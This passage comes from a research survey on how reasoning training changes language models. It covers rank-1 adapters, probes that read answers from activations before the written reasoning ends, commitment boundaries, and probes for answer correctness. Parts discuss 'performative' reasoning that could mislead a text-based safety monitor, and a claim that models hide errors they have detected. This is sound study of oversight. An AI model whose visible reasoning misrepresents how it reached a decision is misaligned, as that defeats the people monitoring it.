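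A vector can fail even when the base model has the mechanism. The method allows one vector per category, at one layer, so it would fail on a behaviour that needs changes at several layers. The training traces were also cut off at 2,048 tokens, while DeepSeek's distilled 7B model averages about 4,000 tokens on MATH500. If the other distilled models write at similar length, their vectors were trained mainly on the first half of a solution, with fewer examples of the later checks and final answers.

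Venhoff and colleagues cite the training loss as a second, independent finding. The vectors for RL pairs became much better at predicting the reasoning model's next token than those for distilled pairs. But the hybrids use these same vectors, so the two findings are closely related. RL also trains a model on text it wrote itself, while distillation uses text from another model. The base model therefore probably predicts an RL-trained model's tokens better from the start, whether or not the two models share mechanisms.

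### One new direction per weight matrix

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, show that a small change can produce much of what distillation teaches, provided that it acts throughout the model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. At rank 1, the smallest possible, the addition consists of two vectors:

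$$W'x = Wx + (a\cdot x)\,b.$$

Here $a\cdot x$ is a number that measures how strongly the input $x$ points along $a$, and $b$ is the direction added to the output. The adapter adds $2b$ for a token where $a\cdot x$ is 2, and nothing where it is 0. Each adapter is in effect a small probe joined to a steering vector. Unlike the hybrid, the adapted model doesn't need a second model to determine when to steer, because the adapter does this itself.

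The researchers trained one adapter for each of three MLP matrices and four attention matrices in each of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's 64 layers, for a total of 448 adapters. The training data were 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they also fine-tuned all of the original model's weights on the same traces.

| Test | Starting model | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
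| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so that row is imprecise. The adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but for a 32-billion-parameter model that can still be several million.

The value of $a\cdot x$ at each token can also be interpreted. One adapter fires consistently on "Wait" and the punctuation around it, and another on single-letter variables. The adapters responded more often than ordinary MLP neurons to reasoning phrases, mathematical symbols and statements of the answer. A language model judged only 22% of the adapters to have one clear meaning, about the same as for the neurons. When Ward and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 values together, 62% of its roughly 2,000 features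 had one clear meaning by the same test, including one for "Hmm" in passages of reflection.

These labels describe when an adapter is active, and the attempt to show what it does was inconclusive. Steering with the adapter directions had little visible effect until the strength exceeded 50 times the normal level, when the model tended to backtrack and write "Wait". Random noise also made a distilled Llama model hesitate, so the backtracking may be a reaction to heavy disturbance rather than the specific effect of an adapter.

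Switching off groups of adapters gave clearer results.

| Adapters left on | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.0% | 91.0% | 58.1% |
| MLP only | 36.7% | 90.0% | 51.5% |
| Attention only | 13.3% | 84.4% | 50.5% |

The MLP adapters matter more than the attention adapters. With only the attention adapters, the model did worse on AIME than before training. Shao and Wu got gains from training the same starting model with its MLPs frozen, but the two results are compatible because attention adapters trained alongside MLP adapters can come to depend on them.

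The rank-1 adapters recovered 73–90% of this model's gain from training on R1's traces, whereas the category vectors in the hybrids recovered at most about 20% of the gain for DeepSeek's distilled models. The conditions differed a good deal. The adapters started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 83.4% on MATH500, and the reference model had learned from 1,000 traces, compared with about 800,000 samples for DeepSeek's. Even so, the adapters bear on the dispute about distillation, because they make it less plausible that a distilled model is hard to rebuild because it has learned many new mechanisms. A few hundred directions, each with its own trigger and spread over all the layers, can produce most of a substantial gain.

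The adapter results don't show that those mechanisms were already in the base model. Training set both vectors in every adapter without constraint, and millions of new parameters could implement a new computation as well as activate an old one. A more direct test would apply the hybrid method to this fine-tuned model with the same freedom, using vectors at every layer. If recovery then rose to the level of the adapters, the low recovery for distilled pairs would be better explained by the single-layer vectors than by distillation.

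## Probing for the answer before it is written

The studies described so far compared two models to find out what reasoning training changed. Researchers can also use a probe on one model as it works through a question, to test how early its activations predict its final answer. Suppose the probe predicts option B after the first sentence, and the model then writes 2,000 tokens weighing A, B, C and D before choosing B. Those tokens may have had little effect on the choice, and a safety monitor that relies on them could be misled about how the model made it.

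### Training a probe on unfinished reasoning

To build such a probe, researchers let the model answer many questions in full and record its activations at every token, along with its final answer. They cut each reasoning trace at a random point and train the probe to predict the final answer from the activations up to the cut. The random cuts keep the probe from relying on the closing sentences, where the answer is usually written. On new questions, they run the probe at every position and track its prediction through the trace.

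A probe can be trained to predict either the model's own final answer or the correct one. These differ whenever the model makes a mistake. If the model gets a quarter of the questions wrong, a probe that perfectly predicts its answers scores only 75% against the correct answers.

The simplest probe uses only the activation of the latest token. That token may be a "the" in the middle of a calculation, with little information about the answer even if an earlier token carried a lot. The model has no need to copy the information to every token, because its attention modules can fetch it from earlier ones. An attention probe does something similar. For the activations $a_1,\dots,a_n$ up to the cut, its score for answer $c$ is

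$$f_c=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(q\cdot a_j)\,(v_c\cdot a_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(q\cdot a_j)}.$$

The learned query vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and the learned value vector $v_c$ determines how strongly the token counts towards answer $c$. For example, three tokens might have $q\cdot a_j$ values of 3, 0 and 0, and $v_c\cdot a_j$ values of 4, 0.1 and −0.2. The attention probe gives the first token about 91% of the weight and returns 3.6. A probe on the last token alone would return −0.2, and a plain average would return 1.3.

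*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses this form alongside simpler ones, such as the average and the maximum over tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) first passes the activations through a small MLP and then adds up several query-value pairs, so that each pair can give weight to different tokens. Both sums in the formula grow by one term per token, so the probe can run during generation with little extra computation.

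*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of probe on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, using questions from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Averaged over all positions in the trace, the best attention probe predicted R1's final answer 88.0% of the time. The best single-token linear probe did so 31.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

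The linear probe may be somewhat better than this suggests, because it used the learning rate and other settings that worked best for the attention probe. These settings matter a great deal, since the attention probe itself scored 25.5% with a learning rate 100 times smaller. Boppana and colleagues trained another attention probe on random labels. It scored 28.2%, and they conclude that the real probe reads out information and does not work out the answer itself. But random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so even a very powerful probe would fail this test. The probe's small size is a better argument for their conclusion, because a probe that can only take a weighted average of simple projections has little capacity to solve an exam question.

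### Probe, forced answer and text monitor

Boppana and colleagues used these probes to look for what they call performative reasoning, in which the model keeps writing as if the question were open even though its activations already predict its answer with high confidence. *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's summary of its own study, makes clear that the term doesn't imply deception. A reward for correct answers gives the model no reason to state its conclusion early.

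They compared the attention probe with two other ways to predict the final answer from an unfinished trace. Forced answering ended the reasoning at the cut, supplied the start of the answer and measured the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D. A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the same partial trace and named the option the model seemed likely to choose, or answered "N/A" if the text didn't indicate one.

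On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were far more accurate than the monitor from the start, for both R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. On one question, about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe assigned option B a probability of more than 90% before R1 had written a word. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction hardly changed. On GPQA Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions usually take several steps, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together.

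To summarise the contrast, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the trace. Their performativity rate is the average difference between the slopes of two curves:

$$\left|\Delta_{\text{probe}}-\Delta_{\text{monitor}}\right|.$$

If the probe rises steadily from 80% to 95% over a trace and the monitor from 30% to 90%, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.60, and the rate is the difference, 0.45. The table gives the measured rates. Its last two columns, from Goodfire's summary, show the results of stopping the model's reasoning as soon as the probe is 95% confident and using the probe's prediction as the answer.

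| Model and test | Rate, probe against monitor | Rate, forced answer against monitor | Tokens saved by stopping early | Share of full accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

On GPQA Diamond, the harder test, R1's rate is close to zero, but GPT-OSS still has about half its MMLU rate. The rate does not measure constant gaps between the probe and the monitor. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead throughout, the rate would be zero even though the text lagged behind the activations.

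Part of the gap on MMLU arises because the monitor is told not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. These rules make sense for measuring what the text reveals, but a monitor free to use its own knowledge could probably predict R1's answer to most MMLU questions from the question alone, since both models usually get them right. The result therefore shows that R1 is slow to state a conclusion in its text, but not that its activations hold something an informed reader couldn't have guessed, which is the case that matters most for safety.

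On MMLU, the gap between probe and monitor early in the trace was smaller for smaller models. The best probes averaged 55.4% for the distilled 1.5B model, 64.5% at 7B, 71.8% at 14B and 73.4% at 32B. Boppana and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since a question that R1 can answer from memory may take a small model several steps. However, many of the probes for the 14B and 32B models failed to learn anything, so unstable training may account for some of the differences.

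### Backtracking and shifts in the probe's prediction

R1 and GPT-OSS had fewer turning points in traces where the probe's confidence in the answer was high throughout, which suggests that "Wait" and similar words are not only a habit. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps at which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and stayed there. These traces had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

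Turning points are about twice as common in responses where the probe is less confident. This link is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests with its claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The comparison is also between whole responses, so a hard question could make the probe less confident and turning points more common without either affecting the other.

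If the connection were closer, the probe's prediction would change just before or after the model changes its reasoning in the text. This happened in one R1 trace, where the question was what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2 until step 38, when the model wrote that the two versions differ and the probe's prediction changed.

This pattern did not hold generally. Boppana and colleagues counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% between two steps, and looked for turning points within the next ten steps. For R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere on MMLU, but not on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, turning points seemed to come before shifts instead. The results changed substantially with other window sizes and thresholds. A loose connection between shifts and turning points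 at the level of single steps is consistent with the attribution graphs for "Wait", which contained no adapter feature for checking a result.

### The commitment boundary

Predicting the final answer early is different from finding the point after which it no longer changes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between an answer being available and the model having committed to it. The correct answer is available at a given point if the model gives it when asked there, and the model has committed to it if it also gives that answer at every later point tested. For example, if forced answers at four successive points are B, C, B and B, and B is correct, the answer is available at the first point, but the model commits to it only at the third.

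Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for this point in three open models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in the answer it gave after sentence $i$. With $p_0$ the confidence without any reasoning and $p_n$ the confidence after the full trace, they set a threshold halfway between the two:

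$$\tau = p_0+\tfrac12(p_n-p_0).$$

A sentence below the threshold counts as "no-guess". A sentence above it is a "final-guess" if the forced answer matches the model's eventual answer, and a "mid-guess" if it doesn't. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, $p_i-p_{i-1}$. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence mostly jumps rather than growing gradually.

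The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens for Gemma and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test. Many traces went through confident wrong answers before the boundary, and these traces were more than twice as long as the others. The forced answer hardly changed after the boundary, although sentences began with "wait" or "but" about as often as before. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

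The study finds that the position of the boundary depends more on the model family than on difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues stress difficulty. The study's selection of traces may explain some of this difference. It excluded every trace in which the model was already right without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5, so it left out the sort of question on which R1 looked most performative.

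"Epiphenomenal" is also too strong a word for their own results. In one test on AIME problems, they slightly changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's text and forced an answer again. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same, but when they altered half, only 72% did. Everything up to the boundary was intact, so the model still took the later text into account. Altering 20% and half of the numbers before the boundary did more damage, leaving 61% and 27% of the answers unchanged, respectively. But in that condition the researchers also removed the rest of the trace, where the model might have recovered.

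A check can be useful even if it doesn't change the answer. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total would have caught a mistake if there had been one. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later tokens are useless, because they could affect the model's confidence or later turns of a conversation, and forced answering measures neither.

The boundary is also harder to find while the model is still writing, because a mid-guess and a final-guess can look equally confident until the rest of the trace is available. Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe to classify the three stages using activations at the ends of recent sentences, and stopped the reasoning when it predicted "final-guess" several times in a row. On held-out MATH-500 problems, stopping after five consecutive predictions kept 98% of gpt-oss-20b's full accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens,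 while stopping after the first kept 89% and saved 39%. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, a probe trained only on mathematics saved just 6% of the tokens and still cut accuracy from 97% to 86%.

In Boppana and colleagues' study, R1 lost about 3% of its accuracy on MMLU when stopped early, which is a rough measure of what the omitted text contributes. The 100.8% figure on GPQA Diamond corresponds to about one extra correct answer among 157 test questions.

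### Answers decodable before any reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed models before they began reasoning. They gave five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models four kinds of two-option questions: whether a statement contains an anachronism, whether a social interaction is acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Each prompt ended in "Let's think step by step:". They took the activation at the final colon and computed a difference-of-means direction between questions the model later answered "yes" and those it answered "no".

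The direction predicted the model's final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 for anachronisms and social interactions, 0.81–0.96 for sport, and 0.69–0.88 for logical deduction. Cox and colleagues argue that scores were lower on logic because reasoning helps most there, so the models presumably work out the answer while writing. This fits the differences between tasks but not the differences between models on the logic task. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, rising from 65.4% to 89.6%, yet it had the highest AUROC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. A larger model may work out more of the answer before it writes and also make better use of its written reasoning.

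To test whether the direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations at every token after the prompt. This flipped correct answers more often than adding random orthogonal directions of the same length, though those had some effect too. The text often changed to match the new answer. In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. They call this confabulation. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the model listed true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

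They take non-entailment as evidence that the direction affects the answer without going through the text. But the steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may simply have raised the probability of "yes" or "no" at that point. They acknowledge this and suggest turning the steering off before the final phrase. Even if the direction influences the answer, that would not show that the model normally uses it this way, because steering can move activations far outside their usual range.

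Calling such answers "pre-committed" also suggests that they are more settled than they are, since an answer that a probe can predict before the reasoning starts may still depend on what the reasoning says. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually gave the same answer without it. But on anachronisms, where the probe was almost perfect, replacing the reasoning with a misleading argument changed more than half of the answers in every model.

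None of the five models is a reasoning model. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, they had some success predicting its answers but little success steering them. *Reasoning Theater* reports no intervention on the directions its probes found, so there is still no evidence that large reasoning models use such directions.

### Answers that appear only as the model writes

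On other tasks, the answer is hard to find with a probe until the model has nearly written it. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve chained sums, such as finding A when A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3. The models had seen three worked examples and wrote out each step in a fixed format, so the researchers could train a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable.

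Before the chain of thought began, the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B decoded the value of A in 17.9% of cases and the value of B, which takes only one addition, in 50.5%. During the chain, accuracy for both rose to nearly 100%, usually a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. Results were similar for eight other models, with at most 26% for A before the chain. When a problem contained an extra variable that the answer didn't need, its value was never easy to decode. Activation patching gave results consistent with the probes. Copying activations from another problem changed the final answer when they came from the written chain, but had little effect when they came from the problem statement.

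Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested 12 tasks with a probe they call Tele-Lens. It takes one activation $h$, passes it through a small trained network, and converts the result into token probabilities with the model's own output matrix $L$:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{GeLU}(hA)\,B\,L\big).$$

Training finds the matrices $A$ and $B$, and GeLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The researchers used the probe on Qwen3-32B and on a 7B model that they had trained with RL on the same tasks, because they assumed that a model familiar with the tasks would plan as far ahead as any other.

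One task, Parity, asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. As the 7B model worked through the sequence, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last. For Qwen3-32B, the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.94. Parity is an unusually strict test because the count so far doesn't reveal the answer while even one digit remains. However, the whole sequence is in the prompt, so a model could have counted ahead internally and had the answer from the start. The model apparently hadn't done so, which is consistent with its near-random accuracy when it has to answer without reasoning.

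On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, the Tele-Lens probe predicted the answer much better than chance within the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu and colleagues think this early signal is a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan, since it was less accurate than the answers the model gives directly with its reasoning turned off. But the gap could also reflect the limits of the probe, which uses only one activation, while a direct answer draws on every layer and all earlier tokens.

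Other measures also pointed to a short planning horizon. A probe on the 7B model's activations ranked the right token in its top five more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy fell for later ones. The activations predicted the total length of the reasoning poorly, except on tasks where it depends on the length of the input. Xu and colleagues then had models skip the reasoning when the probe's early prediction was confident. Qwen3-32B skipped it on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity questions, and average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

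The forum post *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* found no early signal of the answer even on exam questions. It tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 two-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The chains of thought averaged 260 tokens, and single-token linear probes stayed near chance until the last 40. The probes reached the model's own accuracy only in the last 10 tokens.

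### How much of the disagreement is real

These studies use different tasks, answer formats and probes, so their results contradict each other less than their titles do.

| Study | Task | What the probe predicts | Activations used | When it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Short judgements | The model's "yes" or "no" | Last token before reasoning | Before reasoning, less so on logic |
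| Boppana and colleagues | Exam questions | The model's choice of four options | All tokens so far | From the start on MMLU, gradually on GPQA Diamond |
| Kudo and colleagues | Chained sums | A digit | One token at a fixed position | As the model writes each step |
| Xu and colleagues | 12 tasks | The final answer | One token at any position | Partly at the start on easy tasks, at the end on Parity |
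| *Exploring belief states* | Harder exam questions | The correct one of two options | One token among the last 100 | In the last 40 tokens |

Task difficulty is the best-supported explanation, because results vary with it even within studies that kept the probe the same. Cox and colleagues got weaker results on logic than on anachronisms, Boppana and colleagues on GPQA Diamond than on MMLU, and Xu and colleagues on Parity than on CommonsenseQA. Kudo and colleagues also use task difficulty to explain the apparent conflict with Cox's earlier results. They point out that most of Cox's questions can be answered from general knowledge, and that the probe also did poorly on the one task that requires deduction. The number of dependent steps matters most, because the model has a limited number of layers.

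The form of the answer also matters, because a probe may need only a general concept to predict the answer to a two-option question. When Cox and colleagues converted their direction for anachronisms into vocabulary tokens, the top ones included "impossible", which suggests that the probe had found something like implausibility rather than a representation of the specific answer. A general concept like this would not reveal the value of A in a chain of sums. Multiple-choice options also appear in the prompt, so the model can begin to favour one long before it could have produced the answer unaided.

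Probe type explains some of the remaining differences in results. A single-token linear probe works well when researchers know which token to probe, such as the colon in Cox and colleagues' prompts or the fixed positions in Kudo and colleagues' sums. It does badly when it has to work anywhere in a free-form trace. The forum study had only 500 questions and activations with about 5,000 dimensions, so its probes could easily overfit, and its author proposes trying attention probes next. The study also covered only the last 100 tokens, so a probe might still have worked just before the reasoning began. Its labels were the correct answers, which matched the model's own answers on 86% of the questions.

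None of these studies ran every type of probe on the same traces. An attention probe on Parity or the chained sums would be especially informative, because if it also stayed at chance until the final steps, the answer's late appearance would be due to the task rather than to the use of single-token probes.

### Representations before and after reasoning training

If reasoning training taught models to solve more of a problem before writing anything, probes on the question alone should become more accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Reasoning as State Transition*, 2026) tested this on seven models from the Qwen2.5-7B family: two base models, two instruction-tuned models, and three reasoning models made by distillation or RL. For each model, they probed the last token of the question for the correct answer and compared the probe's accuracy with that of the model's written answers. The questions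 were logic puzzles, chains of deductions, mathematics problems and, as a control, factual questions, in true-or-false and multiple-choice form.

Probe accuracy rose much less than the accuracy of written answers. On the logic puzzles, the best of the other models beat the general base model by 2 to 5 points in probe accuracy, while the accuracy of written answers rose by 13 to 33 points. On mathematics, the gains were 11 to 12 points for the probe and 49 to 54 for written answers. These figures probably overstate the difference, because the base model seems to have had trouble writing usable answers. A gain of 54 points on two-option mathematics questions means that it started below 46%, when guessing would give 50%. A probe doesn't have this problem because it always returns one of the options.

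The probe may also compute part of the answer itself instead of extracting it from the model. Zhang and colleagues train a few token embeddings along with the linear classifier. To check for this problem, they applied the probe to a network with random weights. Its accuracy was close to chance on most tasks, but it scored 35–57% on the multiple-choice deductions, where chance is 25%.

Probe accuracy rose during the reasoning on the harder tasks and ended highest for the strong reasoning models. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues had the instruction-tuned model read reasoning written by other models. Its probe accuracy came close to that of the model that wrote the text. Rows of dots, repeated copies of the question and reasoning about unrelated problems did not help, so extra computation alone can't explain the rise. Even the base model's representations improved when it read reasoning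 by DeepSeek-R1.

This suggests that reasoning training mainly changes what the model writes, and that the base model can already use good reasoning when given it. The crosscoder results for RL suggest the same. But a trace that works towards the correct answer increasingly contains it, so the probe may only be detecting what the model has just read. Better text would then raise probe accuracy even if the model did no further reasoning. Deleting every statement of the answer from the borrowed traces before probing would show how much of the improvement remains.

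## Probing for whether and where reasoning goes wrong

Correctness probes are trained to predict whether a model's answer is right, rather than which answer it will give. A developer could use them to stop a model once it has solved a problem or to flag answers that need checking. They detect wrong answers fairly well, though often by picking up on how hard the problem is. So far, they have done poorly at finding the step where the reasoning went wrong.

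### Probing intermediate answers

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, checks it and tries again, so one trace can contain several intermediate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could tell from the model's activations which of these answers were correct. They split each trace into chunks at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the intermediate answer in each chunk and compare it with the correct one. The probe's input was the last layer's activation at the last token of each chunk. The probe could be a small two-layer network, but a linear one was often enough.

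The models were QwQ-32B and five of DeepSeek's distilled models. On new questions from the same dataset, the probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.7. It was over 0.9 for the distilled 32B model on AIME, although that test had only 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems. The probe's probabilities were also well calibrated in most cases, meaning that roughly 80% of the answers it rated 80% likely to be correct were correct.

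Probes transferred well between similar datasets. For the distilled Llama 8B model, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K, about the same as one trained on GSM8K. A probe trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles. On AIME, probes trained on easier math problems ranked answers fairly well (0.69 and 0.76), but their probabilities were off by 25 to 28 percentage points on average.

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the Llama model early on MATH. Stopping at the first intermediate answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be correct cut token use by 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but don't use this information efficiently. The experiment shows that someone reading the activations can use the information, but not whether the model itself does.

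They also suggest that reasoning training strengthens the signal, because a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did much worse. But each model was run on its own text, and the reasoning model's long traces contain checks and repeated answers that the instruction-tuned model's short solutions lack. The reasoning model's probe may have done better because its text contained more evidence.

### Recognising hard problems

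David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, used linear probes to predict much earlier, from Qwen3-8B's first few reasoning tokens, whether its final answer would be correct. The model answered 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. After only four tokens, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the best baseline that used only text length and the model's uncertainty about the next token.

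Four tokens contain hardly any reasoning, so the probe may mainly have recognised how hard the problem was. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a classifier that knew only whether a problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of about 0.77. To reduce this effect, David also measured the probe within each group, where its AUROC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. This removes part of the difficulty effect, but each group still covers two of the benchmark's difficulty levels and many topics. The responses were also limited to 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, so some "incorrect" answers were probably unfinished.

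A stricter control compares attempts at the same problem. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, explains why the usual evaluation can't replace it. AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt, and these pairs come either from the same problem or from different problems:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

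Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs from the same problem. With one attempt per problem, as in David's study, $\lambda$ is zero, and the score depends entirely on how the probe ranks different problems. A probe that measured only difficulty could get a high pooled score, but it would score 0.5 within problems because it would give every attempt at a problem the same score.

Bulut closely reconstructed David's probe and ran it on several attempts per problem. After four tokens, it scored 0.849 on attempts pooled across problems but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. In another test, on 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of the other attempts at a problem predicted whether an attempt was correct with an AUROC of 0.873, without using the attempt's text or activations.

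Bulut's results don't rule out a signal about the particular attempt later in the trace or in larger models. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found such a signal on synthetic logic questions in Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times per token. The probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.758 from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. On a second set of questions, it scored the correct attempt above an incorrect one at the same question in 74% of pairs, but there were only 73 pairs. The same test on grade-school mathematics was inconclusive. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so the visible text contained much of the signal.

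Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models conceal errors they have detected. For Qwen2.5-3B, which is not a reasoning model, their probe reached 0.95 on complete traces and 0.79 after the first step, where a text classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.59. For DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, the probe reached 0.852 on complete traces. But that model made both correct and wrong attempts on only 14 problems, and on these the wrong attempts did not get higher error scores than the correct ones.

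Yuan and colleagues also used the probe to pick the best of 12 attempts at a problem, which requires distinguishing between attempts at the same problem. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 70%, compared with 72% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For the 3B model, the probe did better than a random choice (62% against 56%) but worse than the majority vote (75%). One would expect these results if the probes mainly detected hard problems and only occasionally detected bad attempts.

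Probes for code have the same weakness. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models judge their own programs without reasoning first. When they trained predictors of program correctness on one programming language and tested them on another, AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81 with all problems pooled, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem.

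### Three kinds of wrong answer

A model's answer can be wrong because the problem is too hard for it, because it was unlucky, or because it made a mistake partway through that it couldn't recover from. Even a perfect correctness probe would not distinguish these cases, so it would not show what to do about a wrong answer. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tell them apart using rollouts, which are new continuations sampled from a given point in the trace. They split each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. The rollout rate $\hat p_t$ is the share of rollouts from the end of step $t$ that reach the correct answer. It estimates $V_t$, the true probability of success from that point. Step 0 is the problem before any reasoning.

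A low rollout rate doesn't always mean that the trace is lost, because the model may notice its mistake a few steps later. The best reachable value therefore takes the highest value at the current step or any later one:

$$V_t^*=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'}.$$

It can only stay the same or fall over the course of a trace. For example, with the rollout rates as estimates:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
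| Rollout rate | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 |

At step 1, the best reachable value is 0.55 because the trace reaches that value at step 2. Subhnil and colleagues treat a trace as unrecoverable once the best reachable value is 0.1 or less, so the trace in this example becomes unrecoverable at step 3. The threshold allows for one lucky success in 16 rollouts.

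This gives three types of failure. In a capability gap, the best reachable value is already at or below 0.1 at step 0. In a near miss, it stays above 0.1 to the end, so the model could still have answered correctly when it gave the wrong answer. The third type, called a single-step failure here, becomes unrecoverable at a particular step, like the trace in the table. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) divides failures more coarsely, into those that more attempts would fix and structural ones that persist. Near misses and single-step failures both belong to the fixable group, since a fresh attempt can succeed.

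Subhnil and colleagues sampled 144,000 traces from each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems. About 20% of the 4B model's traces and 17% of the 8B model's were wrong. More than half of the wrong traces were capability gaps, nearly two fifths were single-step failures, and the rest were near misses.

The differences are less sharp than these names suggest. In most single-step failures, the best reachable value was already low just before the failing step, so the trace was often nearly unrecoverable by then. The rollouts also stopped after 4,096 tokens, while the original traces could have up to about 16,000, so some traces may count as unrecoverable only because the model needed more tokens. In Bulut's experiments, a small Ministral model solved 45% of problems from scratch with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 79% with a limit of 8,192, although a small Gemma model hardly improved.

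### What a correctness probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues trained a "confidence probe" to predict whether a trace's final answer was correct. The probe is a small transformer that takes activations from layers 23 and 24 at each step so far as input. At the last step, it detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models.

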